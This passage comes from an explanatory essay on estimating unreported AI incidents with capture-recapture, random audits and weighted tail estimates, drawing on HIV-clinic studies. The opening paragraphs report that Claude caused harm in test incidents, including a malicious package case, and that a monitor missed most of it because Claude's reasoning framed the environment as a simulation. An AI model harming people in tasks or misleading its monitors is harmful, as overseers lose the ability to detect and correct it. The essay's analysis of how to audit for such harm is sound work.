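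Reviewers can also miss harm in a transcript they read. Anthropic tested one of its routine monitors, a separate system from the one it used in the search, on three of the incidents. In the malicious package incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Claude's actions, because Claude's written reasoning led it to treat the whole environment as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half. In another incident, by contrast, the monitor flagged the transcript but would probably have missed it if Claude had not noticed the harm and written about it. Anthropic suggests that the transcript alone may not have been enough to show that any harm occurred.

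Auditors working from transcripts may therefore also need to contact the people or organisations affected. They would need to do so anyway to measure severity in dollars, because a transcript does not show how much a victim lost. Auditors must also decide which transcripts belong to the same incident. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven test runs, four of them attacks on the same company, so a count of harmful transcripts would have overstated the number of incidents.

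### Estimating the total without a list

If no usable list exists, an analyst can try to estimate the number of unseen incidents from the overlap between databases. The method is called capture-recapture, after its use in counting animals. Biologists catch, mark and release some animals, then later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that one database contains *n₁* incidents, another contains *n₂*, and *m* incidents appear in both. The two-list formula, known as the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, is

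*estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m*

Take two invented databases, separate from the main example. The first has 120 incidents, the second has 80, and 24 are in both. The first database therefore caught 24 of the 80 incidents in the second, or 30%. If it also caught 30% of all incidents, the total is 120 / 0.3, or 400. Together the databases contain 176 different incidents, so another 224 appear in neither. Chapman's version of the formula corrects for small counts:

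*(n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1*

This gives 391.

The calculation assumes that an incident's presence in one database makes it no more or less likely to appear in the other. Databases that draw on the same news stories violate this assumption. If the true total is still 400 but shared news coverage raises the overlap from 24 to 60, the estimate falls to 160. If the second database took all 80 of its incidents from the first, the estimate would be 120, and the analyst would conclude that the first database had missed nothing.

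This is a serious problem for AI incidents, because the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both rely on the news. The estimate could instead be too high if companies mostly sent a regulator confidential reports of incidents that journalists had not covered, because the regulator's list and a news database would then overlap very little.

Kolomiiets ran into an extreme version of the copying problem, having planned to compare the aviation records with two global compilations and estimate how many accidents all three had missed. But the compilations had become sources for the dataset, so any overlap would have come partly from copied records. Statistical models can allow for some dependence between lists, but Kolomiiets argues that they cannot correct for comparing a dataset with part of itself.

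Analysts also have to recognise when two entries describe the same incident. If they missed eight of the 24 matches in the invented databases, the estimate would rise from 400 to 600. Aviation records often include a date and an aircraft's registration mark, but AI incidents have no identifier as reliable as that mark. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, found that some kinds of incident are inherently ambiguous to index. One entry might describe a single victim, while another covers a faulty product that harmed hundreds.

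Theodoro tested capture-recapture by using it to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from logs, in a setting where the true number was known. In the main experiment, the 95% confidence interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their records. If those runs count as failures, the result no longer clearly meets the study's 90% target.

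The results depended mostly on which lists were used. Two of the lists were activity logs, and the experiment simultaneously shut down the relays that carried them. The third recorded what had changed in the system by the end of the run and did not depend on the relays. When Theodoro used only the two activity logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. Two news databases may have a similar problem, since both miss an incident if no journalist writes about it.

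The method also fails when cases that are hard to see in one list are more likely to be missing from the others. In a simulation, Theodoro made the activity logs lose 20% more of the actions that were invisible in the end-of-run record. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time. It was barely wider than before, so the output would have given an analyst no reason to distrust it.

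Severe AI incidents could easily follow this pattern. Suppose that companies confidentially settled 40 of the 60 severe incidents in the main invented example, so that those 40 could not reach any database. Two databases each independently contain half of the other 20. Each has ten severe incidents, five appear in both, and the formula gives 10 × 10 / 5, or 20. That is the correct number of incidents that could have become public, but only a third of the true total. The databases would look the same if there had been only 20 severe incidents.

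A random audit can serve as a second list without this weakness, because chance determines which deployments it covers. If auditors investigated a random tenth of all 100,000 deployments in the example, they would expect to find six severe incidents, one of which the deployer had reported. With ten severe incidents among the reports, the formula gives 10 × 6 / 1, or 60. With counts this small, the estimate from a real sample could easily be far from 60, but it would not be too low merely because companies had hidden their worst cases. However, the auditors need a list of deployments from which to draw the sample.

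## How weighting a random follow-up corrects the estimate

An analyst estimates the number of severe incidents by weighting what the auditors find and adding the severe incidents that deployers reported. For simplicity, suppose the regulator has already verified the severity stated in every report, so only the non-reporters' severities are unknown.

### The estimator

As before, *Y* is a deployment's severity, and *R* is 1 if the deployer filed a report and 0 if not. Let *S* be 1 if auditors drew the deployment and audited it, and 0 if not. Auditors draw only from the non-reporters. The inclusion probability η (the Greek letter eta) is the chance that the draw selects a given non-reporter. Each deployment then gets the weight

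*R + (1 − R) × S / η*

This is 1 for a reporter, 1/η for an audited non-reporter and 0 for a non-reporter that nobody audited. The estimated number of severe cases is the sum of the weights of all deployments whose severity is at least *t*:

*estimate = Σ {R + (1 − R) × S / η} × I(Y ≥ t)*

Here *I(Y ≥ t)* is 1 if the severity *Y* reaches the threshold *t* and 0 otherwise. The analyst doesn't know *Y* for the unaudited non-reporters, but she doesn't need it because their weight is zero.

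In the invented example, suppose that auditors draw 2,000 of the 98,000 non-reporters, all with the same chance. Then η is 1/49, and each audited deployment counts as 49. The ten reported severe incidents count once each. Since there are 50 severe incidents among the non-reporters, auditors will find about one on average, but the number varies from draw to draw:

| Severe cases found (invented example) | Estimated total | Chance of this result |
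|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 36% |
| 1 | 59 | 37% |
| 2 | 108 | 19% |
| 3 | 157 | 6% |
| 4 or more | 206 or more | 2% |

The average over all possible draws is 60, the true number, but no single draw can give 60, and more than a third give 10, the same as counting the reports alone. The standard error is 49, so 2,000 audits are far too few for a useful count of severe cases. The same audits give a much better estimate of mild harm. Auditors would find about 41 of the 2,010 unreported mild incidents, and the estimate would usually be within about 600 of the true total of 4,000.

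When every non-reporter has the same chance of an audit, this is the method Hansen and Hurwitz describe in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (2004), a reprint of part of their 1946 article. They weight the respondents' average and the follow-up average by each group's share of the whole. If reporters make up 2% of the whole and have a severe-harm rate of 0.5%, and auditors find one severe case per 2,000 non-reporters, the estimate is 2% × 0.5% + 98% × 0.05% = 0.059%, or 59 in 100,000.

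Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general version, which allows unequal chances of selection, in 1952. *Sample survey theory and methods* notes that R. D. Narain had proposed the same estimator a year earlier. It weights each unit by the inverse of its chance of selection. The estimator was important because it showed that a sample can favour some units over others without biasing the estimate, as long as every unit's chance is known and above zero. *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* (de Waal and Scholtus, 2023) remarks that this weighting may look obvious in hindsight.

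Suppose 8,000 of the non-reporters are hospitals and 30 of the 50 unreported severe incidents happened there. Auditors check one in ten hospitals and one in 75 of the other 90,000 deployments, which again makes 2,000 audits. They can expect to find three severe incidents at hospitals, each given a weight of 10, and about 0.27 elsewhere, each given a weight of 75. The weighted totals are then 30 and 20, which match the true counts. If the analyst instead gave every audited case a weight of 49, her estimate would average about 160 unreported severe incidents, because auditors checked a larger share of hospitals, where such incidents were more common.

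### Why the estimate is right on average

The short proof treats any one deployment's severity and its deployer's reporting decision as fixed, so only the auditors' draw is random.

- If the deployer filed a report, the weight is 1.
- If the deployer did not, the weight is 1/η with probability η and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is η × (1/η) + (1 − η) × 0 = 1.

Either way the expected weight is 1. In symbols,

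*E[R + (1 − R) × S / η | R, X, Y] = R + (1 − R) × η / η = 1*

where *X* again stands for the recorded facts about the deployment. Each severe incident therefore adds 1 to the expected total and every other deployment adds 0, so the expected total is the number of severe incidents.

This argument does not depend on how likely an incident is to be reported. The estimate would be right on average even if deployers hid every severe incident or reported the worst ones first, though an estimate from any single sample may be far off.

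The argument does rely on two conditions, which Levis, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Double sampling for informatively missing data*, set out for gaps in medical records. One is that selection for audit must be unrelated to severity among non-reporters with the same recorded facts:

*P(S = 1 | R = 0, X, Y) = P(S = 1 | R = 0, X) = η*

A lottery guarantees this as long as auditors stick to it. Suppose they also follow up rumours, so that a deployment with a severe incident is four times as likely to be audited as the lottery implies. They will find about four severe cases instead of one, and the estimate will average 210. Auditors can still use rumours if they record them before the draw and give the deployments concerned a higher, known chance of being audited.

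The other condition is positivity, which means that every deployment must have some chance of being audited. If auditors exempt defence contractors and five of the severe incidents happened there, the estimate will average 55 instead of the true 60, however many other deployments they check.

Levis and colleagues prove that under these conditions the data determine the whole distribution of outcomes, as well as the count above one threshold. The reports give the distribution of severity for the reported incidents. Among non-reporters with the same recorded facts, a random draw decides who is audited, so the audited and unaudited have the same distribution of severity. Averaging the distributions for reporters and non-reporters, weighted by the number in each group, gives the distribution for the full list. An analyst can therefore keep the same weights when changing the threshold *t* or replacing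 *I(Y ≥ t)* with the loss in dollars.

In their notation, *S* is 1 only if the follow-up also obtains the outcome, so random selection is not enough if some of the selected deployers refuse. They advise collecting the missing data by a different method from the original data, because whatever kept an outcome off the record the first time may do so again. A deployer that did not answer a first letter asking whether it had anything to report would probably not answer a second. Inspecting its logs and complaints depends less on its willingness to report.

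### Correcting the reports without audits

Since audits are expensive, an analyst might prefer to weight the existing reports instead. She would estimate each deployment's chance of reporting from its recorded facts, then weight each report by one divided by that chance. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2007) traces this method to Horvitz and Thompson, who used almost the same formula but took their probabilities from a survey design, whereas the analyst here has to estimate them. The resulting estimate of harm is unbiased only if the outcomes are missing at random, meaning that severity doesn't affect the chance of a report among deployments with the same recorded facts.

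In the invented example, where severity does matter, an analyst who knew how many deployments had caused harm would count each report about twice and again estimate about 20 severe cases. The correct weight for a severe report is six, but calculating it requires already knowing how many severe incidents went unreported.

Estimated weights can also fail when the data are missing at random. Kang and Schafer simulated a population with an average of 210 in which half the people respond, and the respondents average 200. They gave the analyst transformed versions of the variables that determined who responded, so the obvious statistical model was slightly wrong. The model looked trustworthy, and its predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct model, but the weighted estimates were biased and much less precise. The problem comes from people with a very small chance of responding.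 If the true chance is 2% and the model estimates 1%, the weight doubles from 50 to 100. Auditors who set η themselves do not have this problem.

A selection model also includes the outcome itself in the formula for the chance of a report, as the formula with β does in the discussion of Pareto tails. Noonan, Adediran and colleagues (2022), in *An integrated approach to test for missing not at random*, point out that nobody can estimate the effect of the outcome from the original data, because those data contain only the observed outcomes. An analyst can get an answer by assuming a particular shape for the distribution of severities or for the reporting process, but the reports cannot confirm that assumption, just as they could not separate β from α.

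*Two-phase sampling experiment for propensity score estimation in self-selected samples* (Chen and Kim, 2014) estimates such a model by contacting only people who had already responded. Chen and Kim used a telephone survey conducted before the 2012 Iowa caucuses. Only 15% of people took part, and willingness to do so may have depended on voting intentions. Interviewers called the participants again a month later. Because the participants' first answers were on file, Chen and Kim could see how voting intentions affected the chance of responding the second time. They assumed that voting intentions had affected the first response in the same way.

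That assumption is hard to accept for AI incidents. A regulator could ask every reporting firm for a second report and check whether those with the worst incidents dropped out. This would reveal firms that send one report and then decline to send another, but not firms that hide severe incidents from the start.

### Evidence from HIV clinics

Weighted follow-up has been used most in HIV treatment in sub-Saharan Africa. Many patients who start antiretroviral drugs for HIV later stop coming to the clinic. Some have moved to another clinic and some have died, but clinic staff learn of a death only if someone tells them. Because patients who die stop attending, whether a patient's data are missing depends directly on the outcome being measured.

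*Overestimates of Survival after HAART* (Bisson, Gaolathe and colleagues, 2008) followed 410 adults who had started HIV treatment at a clinic in Botswana. The clinic had lost contact with 68 of them. Staff tried to trace all 68 by telephone and home visits and learned that 40 had died, which raised the number of known deaths from 29 to 69.

Most programmes are too large to trace everyone, and a study from western Kenya shows why weighting then matters. In *Sampling-Based Approaches to Improve Estimation of Mortality among Patient Dropouts*, Yiannoutsos, An and colleagues (2008) studied 8,977 patients, of whom 3,624 had dropped out. Outreach workers looked for 1,143 of the dropouts and found out whether 621 of them were alive or dead. Routine records put mortality one year after enrolment at 1.7%. Adding the deaths that outreach workers had discovered, without weighting them, raised the estimate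 to 2.8%. Weighting the 621 to represent all the dropouts raised it to 9.2% or 9.9%, depending on the method. Most of the correction therefore came from the weights, since each patient found stood for about six dropouts.

*Estimated mortality on HIV treatment* (Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues, 2018), a study in Zambia, comes closest to a textbook design. The researchers started from a list of 165,464 patients at 64 clinics and hospitals in four provinces. They selected 32 of the facilities at random, giving larger ones a higher chance, and then drew lost patients at random within each. Of the 28,111 lost patients, tracers looked for 2,892 (about 10%) and established whether 2,163 of them were alive, leaving a quarter unresolved. About 17% of the lost patients had died. Applying the weights raised estimated two-year mortality from 1.9% to 7.0% (95% interval 5.7% to 8.4%).

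The correction also changed which province had the highest death rate among all patients on treatment, from Eastern Province to Western Province. In Lusaka Province the corrected rate was eight times the original, compared with three times in Eastern Province. A health ministry that relied on routine records would have misjudged where the death rate was highest as well as how many patients were dying. A regulator that compared AI sectors by their reports could make the same mistake if some sectors report more readily than others.

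None of these three studies could check its estimate against a true answer, but a study in Uganda nearly could. Kiragga, Castelnuovo and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of Methods for Correction of Mortality Estimates for Loss to Follow-Up*, compared 5,633 ordinary patients at a clinic in Kampala with 559 patients in a research project at the same clinic. The project had lost only 20 of its patients, so its death records were almost complete. The clinic had lost 806 of the ordinary patients and found out what had happened to 176 of them, so each of the 176 counted as about 4.6 lost patients.

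| Years after starting treatment | Ordinary patients, uncorrected | Ordinary patients, weighted | Research project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 11.2% | 15.6% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 15.8% | 17.5% |
| 3 | 7.4% | 18.5% | 19.0% |

The weighted estimates are much closer to the research project's figures, and by the third year the gap is half a percentage point. Kiragga and colleagues also tried a formula that needs no tracing because it takes its correction from earlier studies of other African programmes. It gave 11.9% for the first year, slightly better than the weighted estimate. AI regulators have no earlier audits to use for such a correction.

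The close match in the third year is weaker evidence than it looks. The clinic did not choose whom to trace at random, and it traced recently lost patients at a higher rate. The two groups also differed, with advanced disease in 89% of patients in the research project and 71% of the others. When Kiragga and colleagues restricted the ordinary patients to those who had started treatment in the same period as the research project, the weighted three-year estimate fell to 11.3%, against 19.0% in the project. They call the change very slight, but it leaves a gap of nearly eight points. The tracers were less likely to find patients who had started early, which may explain part of the gap. The study is good evidence that weighting recovers many hidden deaths, but it doesn't show how accurate a properly random follow-up would be.

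All these studies also had an advantage that auditors of AI incidents will lack, because death was common among the missing. If about 17% of the 2,163 patients in Zambia had died, the estimate is based on roughly 370 deaths. In the invented example, only one non-reporter in 1,960 had a severe incident, so 2,000 audits find about one. The weighting works the same way in both cases, but one more death would hardly have changed the Zambian estimate, while one more severe incident would add 49 to the estimate in the example.

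### Adding predictions to the weights

Plain weighting ignores most of what the regulator knows about the deployments that nobody audited. A refinement is to predict each non-reporter's chance of severe harm from its recorded facts, and then use the audits to correct the predictions. If *m(X)* is the predicted chance, the estimate has three parts:

*reported severe cases + Σ m(X) over all non-reporters + Σ {I(Y ≥ t) − m(X)} / η over audited non-reporters*

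The middle part is the model's prediction for all 98,000 non-reporters in the example. The last part measures the model's error in the audited cases and scales it up to the full list.

Even a very bad model does not bias the estimate, provided the analyst fixed it in advance or fitted it to separate data. If the analyst naively assumes that non-reporters have severe incidents at the same rate as reporters, 0.5%, the model predicts 490 severe cases among the non-reporters, including ten among the 2,000 that auditors check. If the auditors find one, the correction is 49 × (1 − 10), or −441. The estimate is then 10 + 490 − 441 = 59, the same as plain weighting gives. More generally, the expected value of *m(X) × S / η* for any non-reporter is *m(X)*, so the predictions cancel out on average, whether they are right or wrong.

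Levis and colleagues derive the most precise estimator of this type for a harder problem, comparing the effects of two kinds of weight-loss surgery when many patients' later weights are missing. Their method also needs a model of which patients get which operation. If η is known by design, the estimator has no bias in large samples as long as either that model or the models for weight and missing data are correct. A count of severe incidents doesn't compare treatments, so a known η is enough to avoid this bias. De Waal and Scholtus describe the same property in survey statistics, where such estimators are called "model-assisted". They warn that it fails once some people in the sample do not respond, because the choice of model then affects the bias.

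Levis and colleagues tested the method on 13,514 surgery patients whose weight was on record three years later, hiding about a quarter of the results. In one version, the chance of hiding a result depended on the result itself. They then revealed a random 500, 1,000 or 1,500 of the hidden values and compared each method's estimate with the one from the full data. In this version, the methods that assumed missing at random appeared biased, while the double-sampling estimator did not. This is a cleaner test than the one in Uganda because the follow-up was random and the full data came from the same patients. But every follow-up succeeded, and every patient has a weight change to measure, whereas not every incident is severe.

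More recent methods are designed to give more precise estimates from the same follow-up. *Hazard-Based Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Survival in Resampling Designs* (2025) criticises the usual weighted estimates of HIV survival for ignoring clinical records, such as immune cell counts, that help predict who has died. *Targeted maximum likelihood estimation for longitudinal two-stage designs with outcome subsampling* (Landsiedel, Petersen and van der Laan, 2026) develops two estimators that use the patients' full histories. In simulations with 500 to 3,000 patients, the better one had up to 73% less variance than plain weighting, and reductions of 30% to 50% were common.

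Landsiedel and colleagues found that estimating the inclusion probabilities can improve the results even when those probabilities are already known. Suppose that 8,000 of the non-reporters are hospitals and every non-reporter has a one-in-49 chance of an audit. The draw should include about 163 hospitals, but by chance it includes only 125. If each audited hospital counts as 49, based on the known probability, together they represent only 6,125. Weighting by the fraction of hospitals actually drawn makes each count as 64, so that together they represent all 8,000. In the study, a version of this adjustment reduced the variance by up to 36%. With flexible models, however, the standard formulas could understate the uncertainty so much that a 95% confidence interval contained the truth only 76% of the time. The researchers corrected this by fitting the models on one part of the data and measuring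 the errors on another.

Zhang, Chen and Elliott (2016), in *Nonrespondent Subsample Multiple Imputation in Two-Phase Sampling for Nonresponse*, instead use recorded facts to fill in each missing outcome several times with plausible values based on the non-respondents who were followed up. In their simulations, following up even a small share of non-respondents brought substantial gains.

Gains on this scale are unlikely for severe AI incidents. Suppose a model placed 40 of the 50 unreported severe incidents in the riskiest tenth of the non-reporters. Even in that tenth, only one deployment in 245 would have had a severe incident. Using the predictions to adjust the estimate from a uniform draw of 2,000 would reduce the standard error only from 49.0 to 48.9. Almost all of the error comes from whether the draw happens to include one of the few severe cases, and the model does not identify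 which deployments those are. The predictions are much more useful before the draw, when auditors can use them to give riskier deployments a higher chance of selection.

### Testing whether severity affects reporting

With the audits, researchers can also test whether the data were missing at random, which they could not do with the reports alone. Deployments that caused no harm have nothing to report, so the test should compare only harmful incidents. If severity makes no difference to reporting, severe cases should be about as common among the harmful incidents that auditors find as among the reported ones.

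Noonan and colleagues study a general version of this test. The analyst combines the reported and audited cases and fits a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict which cases went unreported. If severity improves the prediction after the model accounts for the recorded facts, the data were not missing at random.

The test works even though auditors check only a fraction of the non-reporters. In the example, the odds that an incident goes unreported are 50 to 10 if it is severe and 2,010 to 1,990 if it is mild, so the odds for severe incidents are about five times as high. Auditing one non-reporter in 49 divides the first number in each pair by 49 on average, which leaves the ratio between the two odds unchanged. Logistic regression estimates this ratio.

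With few audits, however, the test can easily miss a real effect. In the example, the auditors find about 41 mild incidents and one severe one. Ten of the 2,000 reported incidents were severe, and one in 42 is too close to that rate to rule out chance. The auditors would need at least two severe cases for a significant result at the usual 5% level, and they would find that many only about 27% of the time. Noonan and colleagues note that a small random follow-up may be spread too thinly to detect anything, and they propose choosing which cases to recover to give the test more power.

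A non-significant result therefore does not justify assuming that data are missing at random. Levis and colleagues simulated an analyst who runs the test and then chooses an estimator based on the result. The confidence intervals tended to be too narrow because they did not account for the chance that the test had led to the wrong choice. In the invented example, nearly three times out of four, that analyst would use the severe share among reported incidents and estimate about 20 severe cases instead of 60.

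## Estimating the severe tail from weighted data

The weights that correct the count of severe incidents can also correct estimates of how severe they were. The count is easier to estimate than a high quantile, the tail index or total harm, because those depend more on the largest cases, and auditors find very few of them.

### Counts and quantiles

The weighted count is unbiased for any threshold, so an analyst could also use it for incidents of $10 million or more. In the invented example, however, only 3.8 such incidents occur in an average year, and deployers report 0.2 of them. A uniform draw of 2,000 non-reporters has about a 7% chance of including any of the other 3.6. The estimate would therefore be zero in most years and 49 in a few.

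For a high quantile, the analyst ranks the known harmful incidents from most to least severe and adds up their weights until she has the chosen share of the total weight. If *w* is an incident's weight, the severity that a share *p* of harmful incidents reaches is the largest *y* for which

*Σ w × I(Y ≥ y) / Σ w ≥ p*

where both sums run over the reported and audited incidents that caused harm. She divides by the sum of the weights because nobody knows how many harmful incidents there were. *Comparing the Horvitz-Thompson estimator and Hajek estimator* (2025) gives the corresponding formula for totals, named after Jaroslav Hájek. A ratio of two estimates is usually slightly biased, so the most she can expect is consistency, which means that the estimate approaches the truth as the amount of data grows.

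*Estimating weighted quantile treatment effects with missing outcome data by double sampling* (Sun, Haneuse and colleagues, 2023) proves that quantile estimates are consistent when the missing outcomes are not missing at random. The proof requires the same two conditions as the weighted count, plus a positive density of outcomes around the quantile. If severities jumped from $1 million to $5 million with nothing in between, a tiny change in the weights could move the estimate from one to the other.

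Sun and colleagues tested the method on simulated datasets of 10,000 people, using a Pareto distribution to produce the long upper tail. About 35% of the outcomes were missing, for reasons that depended on the outcomes themselves, and a random follow-up recovered 800 of them. They compared two treatment groups at nine quantiles, from the 10th percentile to the 90th. The weighted estimates were about as good as estimates from the full data. Estimates that used only the original outcomes, or assumed that the rest were missing at random, were substantially biased.

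This is good evidence for the weights, but the 90th percentile is not very far into the tail. Each simulated dataset had about 1,000 people above it. In the invented example, $1 million is roughly the 98.5th percentile of harmful incidents, and auditors find about one case above it. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* that weighted quantiles become unreliable when so few observations lie beyond them.

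Suppose the auditors find 41 mild incidents and one severe incident that cost $3 million, and two of the ten severe reports describe larger losses. The total weight is 2,000 + 42 × 49, or 4,058. Counting down from the largest loss, the first two reports have a combined weight of 2, and the audited severe incident raises this to 51. The estimated quantile is therefore $3 million for every share between one in 80 and one in 2,000. If α is 1.2, the true quantiles over that range run from $1.15 million to $17 million.

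### The tail index

If the tail is Pareto, the analyst can use every case above *t* to estimate its shape, instead of relying on the one case that happens to fall at a given quantile. The share of severe incidents for which log(*Y*/*t*) exceeds *u* is then *e^(−αu)*. This is an exponential distribution with an average of 1/α, so the average of log(*Y*/*t*) over the severe cases is an estimate of 1/α. Statisticians call it the Hill estimator, after the author who proposed it in 1975. The weighted version is

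*estimate of 1/α = Σ w × log(Y / t) / Σ w*, over known cases with *Y ≥ t*.

In the invented example, log(*Y*/*t*) averages 0.59 among reported severe incidents and 0.88 among unreported ones. The reported incidents alone would imply an index of 1/0.59 = 1.7, which is α + β in the reporting model. Weighting the two groups by their true sizes, 10 reported and 50 unreported, gives an average of 0.83 and the correct index, 1/0.83 = 1.2.

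Bertail, Chautru and Clémençon (2015), in *Tail index estimation based on survey data*, proved that a version of the Hill estimator adapted to the survey design is consistent under conditions on the chances that the survey selects each unit and each pair of units. In one specific situation, they also proved that the error is approximately normal in large samples, which allows an analyst to calculate confidence intervals. Their simulations showed that ignoring the sampling plan generally causes a significant bias. The same would happen in the invented example, where an analyst who gave ten reports and one typical audited case equal weight would estimate an index of about 1.6, close to the figure she would get without audits.

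*Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Deuber, Li and colleagues, 2021) derives a similar weighted estimator for comparing treatments. The estimator is consistent only if the number of cases above the threshold keeps growing while their share of the data shrinks towards zero. In practice, the analyst has to choose the threshold. A low threshold includes milder incidents that may not follow the Pareto pattern, which would bias the estimate, and a high one leaves too few cases. Deuber and colleagues recommend plotting the estimate against the threshold and using the first range over which it is stable. With audit data there may be no such range, because the estimate jumps whenever the threshold passes a case with a weight of 49.

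The Hill estimator also changes if someone adds the same amount to every loss. Suppose an agency adds $1 million of legal costs to every severe incident, which raises the threshold from $1 million to $2 million. A $3 million loss, which was three times the threshold, becomes a $4 million loss, which is only twice the threshold. The logarithm of that ratio falls from 1.10 to 0.69 and the tail appears lighter, although adding a constant doesn't change the true index. Yu and colleagues address this by subtracting a lower reference value, taken from the data, from both the loss and the threshold before dividing, so that any constant cancels out. But their theory requires the estimator to use only a small fraction of the cases above the reference value, which is difficult with only eleven cases in all.

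### The cost of unequal weights

Eleven severe cases sound like a small but usable sample. Their weights make them worth much less. Suppose the cases vary independently with the same variance σ². Their weighted average then has variance

*σ² × Σ w² / (Σ w)²*

while an ordinary average of *m* cases has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, a formula that statisticians attribute to Leslie Kish:

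*m = (Σ w)² / Σ w²*

With ten reported cases of weight 1 and one audited case of weight 49, the effective sample size is 59² / (10 + 49²) = 3,481 / 2,411, or about 1.4. The audited case alone would give an effective sample size of 1, so the ten reported cases together add only about 0.4.

The formula is rough here because it assumes that weights are unrelated to severity, and the unreported incidents in the example are more severe. But it still shows the main problem, which is that the regulator knows the ten reported severities exactly but must estimate the other 50 from a single case. The next table shows how much the estimate depends on that case. It assumes that the ten reported incidents cost $24 million in total, as they would on average.

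| Loss in the one audited severe case (invented example) | Estimated tail index | Estimated total severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 million | 4.0 | $83 million |
| $3 million | 1.0 | $171 million |
| $10 million | 0.5 | $514 million |
| $100 million | 0.25 | $4.9 billion |
| True index and expected total | 1.2 | $360 million |

If the auditors find no severe case, which happens in 36% of draws, the estimated index is simply the 1.7 from the reports.

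### Total harm and infinite variance

The estimate of total severe harm is the sum of each known severe loss multiplied by its weight. Like the count, it is unbiased for the year's actual total, but it is far more erratic. Zong, Zhu and Zou (2018), in *Improved Horvitz-Thompson Estimator in Survey Sampling*, give the variance of such totals. If auditors draw each non-reporter independently with probability η, it simplifies to

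*(1 − η) / η × Σ Y²*, over severe non-reporters.

Because the losses are squared, one loss of $100 million adds as much to the variance as 10,000 losses of $1 million.

For any given year this sum is finite, since the year contains a limited number of incidents. But the regulator doesn't know in advance how large they will be. Across all the years that a Pareto tail could produce, the expected value of *Y*² is

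*α × t^α × ∫ y^(1 − α) dy*, from *t* to infinity.

When α is 2 or less, this integral is infinite, so the estimate of total harm has infinite variance across possible populations. The average is still finite if α is greater than 1, but extra data improve the estimate very slowly. Halving the typical error of an average takes four times as many cases when the variance is finite, and about 64 times as many when α is 1.2.

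This also makes the estimate misleading in ordinary years. When auditors find exactly one severe case, the estimate falls below the expected total of $360 million almost nine times in ten, and the standard error the analyst calculates from the same data is usually too small as well. The rare draws that contain a catastrophe bring the average back up. Economists who estimate wealth from household surveys have a related problem. *Tracing the invisible rich* points out that underestimating the wealth of the top 1% can strongly bias the estimate for a country.

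A regulator could publish a steadier figure by counting each loss only up to a cap. The capped total has a finite variance whatever the value of α. With a cap of $50 million, the expected total in the invented example is about $223 million. The analyst would state separately that this figure excludes any part of a loss beyond $50 million. Incidents above the cap happen only about once every two years, but the excluded amounts make up 38% of expected harm.

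### Trimming large weights

Reducing the largest weights, called trimming, can also make estimates steadier. Zong and colleagues do this by raising very small inclusion probabilities to a chosen minimum before calculating the weights. In one of their examples, a third of a population of 3,000 had a one-in-1,000 chance of selection. Using 8% in the formula instead cut their weights from 1,000 to 12.5 and reduced the mean squared error, which combines variance and bias, by 37%.

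Before trimming, the estimates were widely scattered around the true average of about 0.8. Trimming reduced the scatter, but almost all of the remaining error was bias. The trimmed estimate was too low by about 0.27, or a third.

Trimming always biases a total of harms downwards, because each audited case then represents fewer incidents. Suppose the analyst in the invented example cuts the weight of 49 to 25. Her count of severe incidents then has a typical error of about 35 instead of 49, but it averages 35 or 36 when the true number is 60. On average, the trimmed count leaves out about half of the unreported severe incidents that the audits were supposed to recover.

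Zong and colleagues also propose a more cautious rule for choosing the minimum, and prove that it keeps the bias small in large samples. The proof assumes that no value in the population exceeds some fixed limit, but a Pareto tail has no upper limit. The rule would also change nothing in the example, where every non-reporter has the same inclusion probability.

In *Robust estimation of economic indicators from survey samples*, Alfons, Templ and Filzmoser fit a weighted Pareto tail to income data and flag any value above the level that only one in 200 cases in the fitted tail should exceed. They then either set its weight to 1 and increase the other weights to compensate, or replace the value with a random draw from the fitted tail. The justification is that a representative outlier is a correct value that resembles others in the population, so it should keep its weight, whereas a nonrepresentative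 outlier is either an error or effectively unique.

An audited loss of $100 million could be representative or unique. The estimate of total harm in the example is $4.9 billion if the loss is representative, but $124 million if it is unique, because its weight should then be 1. The analyst can't tell which is right from one case and has to choose, and a regulator that wants a reassuring figure will be tempted to call every catastrophe unique. It would be more honest to publish both estimates and to set the rule for trimming weights before the audits begin.

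### Estimating missing extremes without audits

Since audits are expensive and produce such erratic estimates, a regulator might prefer to infer the missing cases from the distribution of the reported ones. However, *Accounting for missing data when modelling block maxima* (2025) repeats a complaint that research on extreme values generally neglects missing data, and warns that gaps can lead analysts to underestimate how large rare events will be.

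Zou, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2017), in *Extreme Value Analysis Without the Largest Values*, start from the Hill plot, which shows how the Hill estimate changes as the analyst includes more of the largest observations. For complete Pareto data the plot is jagged but roughly level. If the very largest observations are missing, it becomes a smooth, rising curve. When *d* of them are missing and the analyst uses the next *m*, the estimate averages about

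*(1/α) × {1 − (d/m) × log(1 + m/d)}*

If the 50 largest values are missing and the next 50 are used, the estimate is 31% of the correct value. If the next 500 are used, it is 76%. Zou and colleagues find the values of *d* and α whose curve best fits the plot, and adjust for tails that are not exactly Pareto.

The method works well when its assumption holds. In simulations that removed the 50 largest of 500 Pareto observations, it estimated the number missing accurately, although it overestimated the tail index. Zou and colleagues also applied it to follower counts on the social network Google+ and estimated that about 150 of the most-followed users were missing. After they removed another 400 themselves, the estimate rose to about 550, as it should, while the estimated index stayed between 0.5 and 0.6.

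Zou and colleagues also applied the method to 125 earthquakes that killed at least 1,000 people between 1900 and 2014. It indicated that 15 to 20 of the deadliest were missing, but earthquakes that deadly are unlikely to have gone unrecorded. They mention physical limits on the size of earthquakes and better rescue work as possible reasons for a shortage of very large values. The method therefore cannot distinguish disasters omitted from the data from disasters that never happened.

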